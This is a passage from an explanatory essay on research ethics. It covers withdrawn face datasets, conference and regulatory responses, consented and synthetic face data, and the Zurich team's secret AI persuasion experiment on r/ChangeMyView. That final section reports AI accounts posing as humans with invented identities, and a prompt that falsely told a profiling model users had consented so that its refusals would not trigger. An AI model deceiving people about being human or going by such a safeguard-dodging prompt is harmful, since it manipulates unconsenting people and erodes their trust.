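But Lv and colleagues never mention DukeMTMC or its withdrawal in the paper or its supplement. The closest they come is a general statement that public re-identification datasets are "usually non-consensual surveillance data". So the chairs seem to have approved a paper that didn't meet the second condition, the one most likely to influence other researchers. Readers see two ordinary benchmarks and can't tell that the conference rejected a third.

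The ethics reviewers' main objection also seems to apply to Market-1501, which comes from cameras on another university's campus. The conference let the results on that dataset stay, apparently because nobody had withdrawn it.

### What the rules say now

The computer-vision conference CVPR added a question about withdrawn datasets to its advice for authors on 8 November 2021, according to the update log in its *Author Guidelines* (2021). Papers were due ten days later, leaving authors little time to redo experiments.

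*About Datasets*, a help page by Kellenberger, gives the fullest version of the advice. It doesn't name a conference, but it has the same examples as CVPR's guidelines and almost the same ban on requiring comparisons. It advises authors that papers should "generally" not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, because doing so may involve ethical violations or legal trouble. Authors who feel they need such data, for example because "fair comparison is impossible in any other way", must explain why in some detail. The page recommends leaving the dataset out and, if necessary, explaining that this affects some comparisons with earlier work.

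Under CVPR's 2026 reviewer guidelines, using a withdrawn dataset is "not in itself grounds for rejection". Reviewers should flag it to the chairs and consider whether the authors give a compelling reason for the choice and whether another dataset would have worked. If the paper would be good enough without those experiments, reviewers can advise the authors to remove them. Reviewers and area chairs cannot require a comparison on withdrawn data.

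NeurIPS has a stricter rule. Under its Code of Ethics, authors should no longer use datasets that the original author has taken down, except "for the purposes of audit or critical assessment". NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) introduced the code as new that year and called it a "minimal standard". NeurIPS (2022) also reported adding a list of withdrawn datasets so that authors and reviewers could check what they were using. The list gives only "some indication" of known cases, so under the code authors should also check with a dataset's creators that it is still available.

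The NeurIPS (2026) handbook repeats the rule and sets penalties for violating the code. The organisers can investigate even after publication and may revoke a paper's publication status. The penalties are nearly the same as those for authors and reviewers who collude, and their wording includes "colluding parties", so the organisers may not have had datasets in mind when they wrote them.

The NeurIPS exception for audits would cover a study like Dulhanty and Wong's, but not a new method for recognising partly hidden people. Researchers proposing such a method could try CVPR's exception by arguing that they need Occluded-Duke to compare their method with earlier ones. CVPR therefore leaves room for the most common reason researchers give for using the Duke data, though they must defend it to people who can refuse.

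CVPR's rule that reviewers can't demand comparisons on withdrawn datasets is probably the most useful part of either policy. Researchers who leave out such a dataset can now cite the rule if a reviewer asks for the usual scores. The rule puts very little burden on the field.

Neither policy makes clear which derivatives it covers. CVPR gives DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative, as an example of a withdrawn dataset, so its rule must cover some of them. The NeurIPS rule depends on what "the original author" took down, so it is unclear whether it covers a derivative that its own maker still offers. A rule that covered every derivative would exclude CIFAR-10, which comes from Tiny Images, but one that covered none would permit nearly all current use of the Duke data. The policies also don't mention pre-trained models, although much of the later use of MS-Celeb-1M was through models pre-trained on it.

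Both conferences also let a dataset's creators decide whether to withdraw it. If they haven't withdrawn a public dataset, CVPR encourages authors to check how the creators got consent, but doesn't require it. The rule therefore gives less protection to people whose images are in a dataset that stays online than to people whose images are in one that its creators withdrew after criticism.

### Who checks

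The 2020 case shows that a conference can make authors remove results, but it is much harder to find out how often this happens. CVPR keeps its reviews confidential. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, according to its datasets track guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). Outsiders might never know if a chair privately asked authors to remove an experiment or rejected a paper because of its data.

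Papers that used Duke's data before the rules existed don't count as violations. Princeton CITP, the university centre that hosted Peng and colleagues' blog post, named CVPR among the venues that published the 135 papers they had found by 2020. A fair test would count how many papers from CVPR 2022 onward use withdrawn data and how many of those explain why. CVPR's accepted papers are free online, so someone could run this test without the conference's help.

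Both systems rely on reviewers to notice the problem, and in 2020 all four reviewers missed it. In the datasets track, NeurIPS asks reviewers to request an ethics review when a paper seems to raise an issue under the code and they aren't confident about judging it or suggesting a remedy. This doesn't help a reviewer who has never heard of the withdrawal. CVPR's guidelines help a little by naming two withdrawn datasets. A program could also search each submission for the listed names of withdrawn datasets and alert a chair. This would catch most papers that use DukeMTMC-reID, but it would miss authors who call their data "ms1m" or "80M Tiny ImageNet" unless the list included those names too.

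### A standard way to withdraw a dataset

Reviewers can't enforce a dataset's withdrawal unless someone explains it to them. Luccioni and colleagues therefore proposed that creators publish a six-part report explaining the withdrawal. They illustrated it with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million scraped faces for training programs to detect emotions. In the example, the creators had kept the email addresses of everyone who downloaded the dataset.

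- **Reasons.** The lab explains that it is withdrawing the data because of how it scraped the photos, doubts that faces reliably show emotions, and possible harm from later uses.
- **Plan.** It emails everyone who downloaded the data and asks them to stop using it. It also asks a site with a copy to put up a notice in place of the files within 30 days. A plan should say which derivatives are affected too.
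- **Appeals.** Users have 30 days to ask for more time or other changes, and the lab answers within 15 days.
- **Timeline.** The lab takes the data offline 30 days after the announcement.
- **Later access.** The lab keeps a complete copy for approved researchers who study fairness or audit systems, but not for anyone who wants to train face recognition or emotion detection programs.
- **Publication check.** Researchers with approval attach it to their submissions. Conferences could ask all other authors to confirm that they haven't used withdrawn data.

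The withdrawal report would be linked to a permanent identifier for the dataset, such as the DOI that many journal articles have. The information behind the identifier can change, so a link in an old paper could lead to the report instead of a dead page. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found DOIs for only about 3% of computer-vision datasets. They also wanted a conference or professional body to run a central registry of these reports, where anyone, not just a dataset's creators, could report a problem with it.

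This would have given the student whose thesis depended on DukeMTMC an explanation, and required the Tiny Images creators to say in their letter what they thought about CIFAR and the other subsets. Keeping a restricted copy also allows audits without leaving the dataset available to everyone.

The 30-day wait is harder to defend for a dataset that anyone can download, because announcing the withdrawal would prompt people to save a copy. But Luccioni and colleagues say the timeline should depend on the continuing harm, so a creator could close downloads immediately and hear appeals afterwards. Duke also couldn't have sent the emails, because it didn't know who had its data. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that a company can keep a private copy and use it in products without leaving any citation to trace.

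Parts of the proposal now exist. The NeurIPS list and audit exception resemble the proposed registry and restricted access, though the conference may not have taken them from the paper. The dataset sites Kaggle and Hugging Face issue DOIs. But two years after the proposal, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reported that there was still no standard process.

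### The warning labels on Papers with Code

For several years, Papers with Code, a free catalogue of papers, datasets and benchmark scores owned by Meta, was the nearest thing to a working registry. Longjohn and colleagues show that its page for Tiny Images had the warning "This dataset has been retracted and should not be used" near the top. The site also marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, and Luccioni and colleagues found that this note had spread to other catalogues, including Google Dataset Search. Researchers could therefore see the warning while looking for data, even if they didn't know to check for one.

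Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025 without notice, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota wants to replace the site, so it has an interest in stressing what people lost. It reports that the site's address began redirecting to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, and that the entries for 5,628 datasets were no longer available there. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Arnaud asked what had happened to datasets he had uploaded and said nobody had told him about the closure.

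Some of the information survives. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) points to a final copy of the catalogue on GitHub, which includes datasets but is no longer updated, and an archived entry for DukeMTMC-reID still has its withdrawal note. But only people who look for an archived warning are likely to see it. Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* describes a revived site with about 3,000 evaluations and a banner above a paper's abstract when the paper has a predecessor or follow-up. A similar banner could tell readers that a paper used withdrawn data, though it isn't clear whether even the old dataset labels have come back.

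Luccioni and colleagues had argued that a registry needs a well-funded host with a long-term commitment, such as a major conference. The closure supports their argument, because the company had no obligation to keep the labels online and the creators who relied on them had no say in the decision.

### Retracted papers get cited too

Scientific journals have a more developed system for retractions. They publish notices, and public databases collect them. If notices and databases were enough, people would rarely cite retracted papers.

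*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) sampled 400 papers at random from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of research, had records for 397 of them. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so anyone who checked there could usually see the retraction.

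The 53% isn't directly comparable to the dataset figures because it is the share of retracted papers with any late citation, while Peng and colleagues counted how often people used particular datasets. A citation may also be a criticism. Gracia tried to check this, but the check failed its own quality test. Of the 24 citations it did confirm, 15 relied on the paper's results and none mentioned the retraction, but 24 citations are too few to estimate a rate. The median paper received one late citation, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Without a comparison to similar papers that weren't retracted, we can't tell how many citations the notices prevented.

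Even so, a dataset registry probably wouldn't work better than retractions do. A retraction often means that a result may be wrong, so careful researchers have a selfish reason to avoid it. They have no such reason to avoid DukeMTMC-reID, which works as well as a benchmark now as it did before Duke took it down.

Gracia's other tests suggest that labels work best when they stay attached to the material. peS2o, a collection of scientific text for training language models, contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate test, five language models saw an original and a corrected passage from EU law side by side and picked the corrected one 53% of the time, about as often as chance. When each passage had its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models picked correctly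 at least 99% of the time. Researchers may respond differently from language models, and may have reasons to ignore a label, but someone who downloads a derivative from a file-sharing site won't see a warning that is only on the original page.

### Orders to delete models

A regulator can order a company to delete a model, which neither a dataset creator nor a conference can do. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Ever Inc., also known as Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Ever had deceived its customers by not telling them how it used their photos to train face recognition. As Luccioni and colleagues report, the company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

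The order let Ever keep the photos of people who still used the app, but not the models it had trained on those photos. Dulhanty and Wong's results suggest that deleting one person's photo does little to protect them from face recognition. But deleting a model protects everyone it could have recognised, at least until the company trains another one on lawfully obtained data.

The FTC could order Ever to delete its models because Ever had collected the photos, trained the models and kept both. Many other groups trained models on Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset, so an order against Microsoft wouldn't cover those models. The FTC's case also relied on Ever having misled its own customers, which is a narrower legal basis than a general right to consent. A lab that scrapes strangers' photos may never have told them anything, so it may not have misled them.

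The FTC has used this remedy only occasionally. Its 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, covered algorithms built on data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered face recognition in shops, and required the company to tell third parties to delete images and algorithms too. The Rite Aid order comes closer to addressing the problem of copies, but the company knew who its suppliers were. All three cases involved a business and its own customers, not a research dataset that strangers had downloaded.

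Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example if it processed the data unlawfully. A university lab could try to invoke the article's exception for scientific research, which applies where erasure would seriously impair the work. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said regulators could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

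People can use this right only if they know who has their picture, and most people in scraped datasets don't. None of the withdrawals in the earlier cases began with an erasure request. Even someone who finds their data may be sent elsewhere, like the person who found their medical records through LAION-5B.

Machine unlearning techniques aim to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, which might let a company honour a request without starting again. Luccioni and colleagues caution that researchers have recovered details of the original data even after a model was retrained on a version with parts removed. A regulator would therefore need evidence that the technique had worked, and deleting the whole model is simpler to verify.

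Private lawsuits also put pressure on companies. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and people have sued IBM and the face recognition company Clearview AI under the same law. Luccioni and colleagues point out that people who use a legally troubled dataset may become liable even if they didn't know about the problem. That risk gives companies a better reason to check a registry than a request from the dataset's creator does.

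They also suggest a way to give voluntary rules some legal force. If a company publicly promised to follow their withdrawal procedure and then kept using withdrawn data, the FTC or a state attorney general could generally treat the broken promise as deceptive. The company would first have to make the promise, and someone would have to discover the breach.

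## Face data collected with consent, and synthetic faces

Researchers will find it easier to give up withdrawn datasets if they have a substitute that works. Two options are pictures of people who agreed to take part and synthetic pictures of people who don't exist. Both have improved a lot since 2019, but the consented datasets are still small, and most face generators were trained on scraped photos.

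### What Sony's participants agreed to

In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which developers can use to check whether their programs work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 pictures of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Sony hired data companies to recruit people online. The participants uploaded photos of themselves, including old ones, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone.

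Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, participants agreed to the public release of their images and to their use in testing commercial and non-commercial AI. The recruitment messages warned them that strangers might misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. An ethics board approved the project, which its reviewers considered minimal risk because people run similar risks when they post photos online.

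Sony required the data companies to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median participant got 12 times that. Prabhu and Birhane had worried that paid collections would fill up with people who need the money. FHIBE shows some sign of this, since 71.5% of its pictures come from lower-middle-income countries. Sony aimed for an even spread of ancestries but ended up with a disproportionate number of African and Asian participants. Older datasets mostly neglected Africa and Asia, though, so the imbalance makes FHIBE more useful for finding bias.

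Sony also protected bystanders in the background by using a program to paint over them, and people then checked the results. The program was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was itself trained on other people's scraped photos.

A signed form doesn't prove that the person who signed it is the one in the picture. Sony rejected 5,855 images over problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because something suggested that the sender wasn't the subject. The team then picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random, searched online for their photos by hand, and removed the 14 people they found. At that rate, about 57 of the people they didn't check would also be found online. Some of them may have posted their own photos, but FHIBE probably still includes a few people who never agreed to be in it. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay contributed to the problem, because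 the data companies offered more for groups that were hard to recruit.

### How a participant can leave

Participants can revoke their consent at any time and keep the money. Hutiri and Hoag describe what happens next:

1. The participant contacts Sony, which confirms who they are.
2. Sony removes their pictures and labels, normally within 30 days. If it can, it adds pictures of someone similar.
3. Sony publishes a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it.

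Unlike Duke, Sony can reach its users, because it made them register with their name, organisation and purpose before they could download anything.

Under FHIBE's consent form, withdrawing doesn't affect software or publications that other people have already derived from the data. This would have been a large gap for MS-Celeb-1M, because many models were pre-trained on it. It matters less for FHIBE, whose terms forbid training on the pictures except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias, though Sony doesn't monitor how people use the files.

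In October 2026 Sony recalled every copy of FHIBE downloaded from its site. Its *Website Terms of Use*, updated on 8 October, ended those users' licences and told them to delete the dataset. Anyone who still needs it can get it from Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony gives no reason for the recall, and nothing suggests that participants had asked to leave. The recall is about as easy to comply with as one can be, because users lose only the time it takes to download the files again. Even so, nobody seems to have published figures on how many complied. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) pointed out, about the platform, that it is easier to put special terms in a licence than to enforce them.

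### What the benchmark revealed

Xiang and colleagues tested three face recognition models on FHIBE, and all three were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The dataset's detailed labels helped explain the gap by showing that these participants' hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. Dulhanty and Wong had suspected that a similar gap came from a shortage of women in the training data. If hairstyles are the main cause, developers could work on that directly, without collecting more women's faces.

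One face detector did worse on men, partly because it missed bald heads. Programs that divide a face into parts had trouble with grey beards. Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what people's jobs were. Some of its answers were "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", and it gave these more often for some groups than others.

The labels can also help explain conflicting results from different datasets. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an earlier fairness dataset. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible. The apparent effect of skin tone may therefore have come mostly from how people were standing or what was in front of them.

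Two of the three recognition models were trained on cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, and the third on VGGFace2, another withdrawn dataset. Xiang and colleagues didn't need a copy of either dataset for this work, which is close to audit use. Consented pictures and a published model are enough for this kind of audit.

### How much consent costs

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, not counting the cost of the 25 staff who worked on the project at various points over two to three years.

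| Dataset | People | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 images | Paid participants |
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Consenting participants |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Consenting participants |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,500 | 494,000 images | Scraped |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million images | Scraped |
| WebFace260M | 4 million | 260 million images | Scraped |

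At $10.75 per image, a dataset as big as MS-Celeb-1M would cost about $108 million, even if every picture were usable. That estimate is probably too high for a training set, which doesn't need such detailed labels. A university couldn't afford anything close to that, but a large technology company could.

Consent also affects who gets included. Sony didn't accept residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, apparently because of state privacy laws. Its dataset was meant to treat participants well, but it therefore excludes the people with the strongest legal protection in the United States.

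### Paid actors and filmed pedestrians

Meta made both versions of Casual Conversations to test programs for bias. Participants gave their own age and gender, and trained annotators labelled their skin tone. Xiang and colleagues note that the videos mostly show people's heads and shoulders, indoors and facing the camera. That is fine for testing a face detector, but not for testing a program that has to recognise people in the street. Xiang and colleagues also found no detailed account of how Meta got consent for version 2.

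Meta also used consenting people in misuse research. For its deepfake detection dataset, released in 2020, it paid more than 3,400 actors, who agreed to have their faces swapped in videos. Consent suits this research well because the traces of editing used to detect a fake don't depend on whether the person agreed. Making a fake video of someone who hasn't agreed would also come close to the harm the research is meant to prevent.

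For person re-identification, the closest consented replacement for DukeMTMC may be MP-ReID, a dataset of 1,930 people filmed by 12 fixed cameras and a drone. Ha, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* that they got an ethics board's approval, put up notices, obscured people's faces and deleted the raw footage. Users must sign an agreement not to use the data commercially. MP-ReID has about as many people as DukeMTMC and more than Market-1501, so size isn't a good reason to keep using either of the older datasets.

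The consent is harder to judge. Ha and colleagues write that people entering the filming area gave "explicit consent", but they don't explain how they got it from 1,930 pedestrians, or whether those people can later withdraw from the dataset.

### How a program invents a person

A face recognition model needs many pictures of each person to learn from. A generator therefore has to draw the same invented person again and again, in different poses and lighting. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, do this as follows:

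1. They start from the lists of numbers that ArcFace uses to describe faces. A program learns what the lists for real faces look like, then makes up new ones for a chosen age, race and gender. Each new list stands for one invented person.
2. A second program, Arc2Face, works in the opposite direction and draws a face that fits the list.
3. Filters remove faces with visible defects, faces that don't match the requested traits, and people who look too much like each other. About 15,000 of the original 28,000 invented people are left.
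4. Other image generators put each person into about ten different scenes, which gives 150,000 pictures.

The pictures of one person have to vary enough to be useful, but not so much that they seem to show somebody else. In SynFace, an early synthetic dataset from 2021, some pictures vary too much. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that a human reviewer would probably not think they show the same person.

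### How well do synthetic faces work?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared 25 synthetic datasets in 2025, mostly using results that the datasets' creators had reported. The fairest comparison is between models trained on roughly 500,000 pictures each. The models had to say whether two real photos showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. These are average scores on five standard tests:

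| Training data | Origin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Real, scraped | 94.7% |
| VariFace | Synthetic, not public | 94.1% |
| MorphFace | Synthetic, obtained on request | 93.3% |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic, public | 92.0% |
| DigiFace-1M | Synthetic, from consented face scans | 83.5% |
| SynFace | Synthetic, public | 67.9% |

No synthetic dataset beat the real one at equal size. VariFace reached 95.7% with more pictures, but it isn't public. The best public dataset, Vec2Face, scored 93.5%. Models trained on synthetic faces also did worse on some kinds of photos than the average suggests. When one photo showed the face from the side, the model trained on the smaller version of Vec2Face was wrong 11% of the time, compared with under 5% for the model trained on real faces.

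CASIA-WebFace is also fairly easy to match, since it has about a twentieth as many images as MS-Celeb-1M. Matching it is good enough for many university experiments, but doesn't show that synthetic faces can replace the datasets used to train the best recognition models.

Synthetic faces may be better suited to testing. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones to see whether both kinds of test would rank the models in the same order. MorphFace and Vec2Face averaged 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, only slightly below the agreement among the real tests. Their scores were lowest, at just under 0.8, when the models had to avoid every false match. Two datasets that their creators had designed specifically for testing matched the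 real rankings very poorly, and one of them tended to put the models in reverse order.

This is good evidence that a synthetic test can tell strong models from weak ones, but the mix of models may make the task look easier than it is. Seven of the 24 models were trained only on synthetic faces, two of them on faces from Vec2Face's own generator. Ranking ten leading models with close scores would be a more convincing test.

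SynthFaces might help reduce racial bias. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a recognition model on 500,000 of their synthetic faces and set it to allow one false match in a thousand. Averaged over five tests, the racial group with the highest rate of missed matches had a rate 10% above the overall rate. The gap was 53% for a model trained on Vec2Face. But the SynthFaces model was less accurate overall, and this relative gap can shrink simply because a model misses more matches for everyone.

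### The real faces behind the synthetic ones

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that synthetic faces allow research to continue while "eliminating consent violations". This is true of the pictures a new user downloads, but usually not of the programs that made them.

The program that invents the people in SynthFaces, for example, was trained on about 50,000 real faces from three portrait collections. Arc2Face, which generates their images, was built using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the withdrawn dataset WebFace42M. Karpukhin and colleagues also use ArcFace, so they most likely depend on MS-Celeb-1M too. If every model derived from withdrawn faces disappeared, they would probably have to rebuild most of their pipeline. Because they used real faces, they "do not claim a formal privacy guarantee", but their comparison table still lists SynthFaces as private.

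Microsoft, which had earlier released MS-Celeb-1M, built DigiFace-1M from 3D scans of 511 people who had agreed to take part. The company mixed their features and added hair, clothes and accessories to produce more than a million pictures of 110,000 invented people. This approach comes much closer to solving the consent problem, but the faces look artificial, and a model trained on them makes about three times as many mistakes as one trained on CASIA-WebFace.

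Another group made the DigiFace pictures more realistic by running them through Arc2Face. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.1%, but the new dataset now depends on WebFace42M too. Researchers apparently can't yet get synthetic faces that both have a clean origin and work well. More scans might narrow the accuracy gap, and at Sony's prices a company could afford a few thousand more participants.

### Can a real person show up among the invented ones?

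A generator trained on scraped faces could still protect people if the faces it produced didn't look like any real person. The risk is identity leakage, where a generated face closely resembles someone in the training data.

Karpukhin and colleagues measured the distance between each invented face and the most similar real one in their training data, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The average was 0.74, compared with 0.43 for faces made by blending real ones. This is encouraging, but a few faces could still be near-copies despite the high average. They also compared their faces only with the roughly 50,000 used to train the first program, and not with those of the two million people in WebFace42M, which Arc2Face was trained on.

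The results for other datasets are mixed. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, another research group found leakage in DCFace, a popular synthetic dataset from 2023, while MorphFace's creators found little in their own. Tests on HyperFace could neither confirm nor rule out leakage, and the resemblance was strongest in pictures of children. Much of this evidence comes from people checking their own datasets with their own measures. An independent group could provide better evidence by searching all the public synthetic datasets for matches with the scraped ones and reporting the closest ones, but it would need copies of withdrawn data.

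### Which studies can switch?

Researchers who test for bias can mostly switch to consented pictures. People know their own age and ancestry better than an annotator who guesses from a photo, and FHIBE works for many more tasks than earlier consented datasets. The main argument for scraped pictures is that they are more varied, which Xiang and colleagues concede. They found that many programs scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a company that tested only on FHIBE might overestimate how well its product will work. Small groups are also a problem, because FHIBE typically has only nine pictures for a specific combination of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone.

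Researchers comparing training methods for face recognition can use synthetic faces. They lose a few points of accuracy, but this hardly matters as long as everyone uses the same dataset. The loss matters a lot more to companies that sell face recognition, and neither consented nor synthetic data seems good enough yet for them to give up scraped photos voluntarily.

Some audits, such as Dulhanty and Wong's, still need the original data, but re-identification tests are the hardest to run on consented or synthetic faces. Synthetic faces are no use for them. FHIBE contains real people, but its terms forbid any attempt to identify them, and participants agreed to take part on that basis. A researcher who wants to know how easily a stranger can identify someone from a photo would need new volunteers who consent to such attempts. Such a study is possible, but people who worry more about being found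 would be less likely to sign up.

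## Persuasion tests on Reddit and phishing tests on volunteers

Asking for consent can change who takes part in a study. In tests of persuasion and fraud, it can also change how participants behave, because people who expect to be manipulated may be more careful. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich avoided this problem by using AI to argue with people on Reddit, through accounts that posed as human, without telling them about the study. At about the same time, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing emails, but sent them to people who had signed up for a study. Both projects went through ethics review.

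### Arguing with strangers on r/ChangeMyView

The Zurich team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", so researchers can count successful arguments without running a survey.

The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions, to which a program assigned posts at random:

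- **Generic.** The AI models saw only the post.
- **Personalization.** The models also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community aligned.** The team used a model with extra training on older comments that had earned deltas.

For each post the models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best one, and an account posted it. These are the success rates in the draft:

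| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and the personalized comments did better than those of 99% of regular commenters.

AI probably did better than the average commenter, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The team left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives a success rate of about 8%, a little under three times the human rate. The team also compared the best of 16 AI replies with everything people wrote, including careless replies. A delta records that someone acknowledged a change of view in a forum that day, and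 the change may not last.

Personalization was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it had almost no measurable effect. The difference between 18% and 17% is far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, so the team could have reported nearly the same result without the profiling.

### Invented survivors and a false claim of consent

Some of the accounts were given made-up life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes comments written as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person. Their definition included ordinary jobs, so most of these claims may have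 been much less shocking than the ones in the news. They used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions about identity.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The team presumably wrote this to keep the model's safeguards from triggering a refusal over consent.

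The team said one of its members had read every comment before it went online, to make sure none was harmful. This check can't have been very strict, since The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

### Advice that the researchers could ignore

The university's Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the proposal in April 2024. As Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports, the application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and only one of them involved AI accounts in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to

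- justify their approach better;
- inform participants as much as possible; and
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers didn't tell participants about the experiment until it was over, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The university told 404 Media that they were free to do so, because the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force and researchers are responsible for their own projects. The committee had asked for changes that the team didn't make, yet the draft says that the committee "approved" the study, which a reader would take to mean that it had found the design acceptable.

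The team also seems to have changed the design after the review. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), an account by the forum's volunteer moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the researchers then switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee.

It isn't clear who was responsible by then. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes Zurich's data protection commissioner, who didn't know whether any investigation should look at the university or at individuals. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, and that nobody from the university was working on it at the time. But the committee had told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The lead researcher and the principal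 investigator may have been different people, or the university may have described its role differently once the story became international news.

An American ethics board could have rejected the plan or refused to waive consent under the Common Rule. That would have been an improvement, but Duke's lab had binding conditions too, and broke them. In both cases, the reviewers apparently learned what had happened only after other people complained or asked questions. Requiring researchers to report changes and show the board the final materials would help more if somebody checked both before the study began.

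### The defence and the objections

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after finishing the study. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance to society justified the study. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", and that people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own views, so the comments gave them something they had asked for. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) quotes a later comment in which the researchers added that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real manipulators wouldn't announce themselves.

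The moderators didn't accept any of this. In their view, people had come to discuss their opinions with other humans, and nobody had agreed to take part in an experiment or to have an AI profile them. They would have refused permission if the team had asked. They also thought the study showed nothing new, and noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on members. Finally, they argued that letting the team publish would give other researchers a reason to do the same to other communities.

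They accepted research that observed discussions but objected to secretly manipulating members. One moderator told Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in science, that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and sent a list of studies it had taken part in (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

The university told the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal" and that the study had produced important insights. The information scientist Casey Fiesler disagreed, saying that deceiving people in an online community without their consent isn't low risk and that the reaction showed harm had occurred. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab that works with online communities, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

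Her concern is hard to address by checking individual comments. If members start to suspect every stranger of being an AI, the forum stops being useful, even for people who never saw any of the comments. This can happen even if each comment is harmless, like a sensible one about teachers' pay. The researchers seem to have looked for harm only in what the comments said.

The researchers' point that people on this forum ask for counterarguments is stronger than the critics allowed, since most of the internet is different. People who post there have invited others to persuade them, but on the understanding that the replies came from people, and that a commenter who described surviving a rape had probably survived one.

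### What happened to the results

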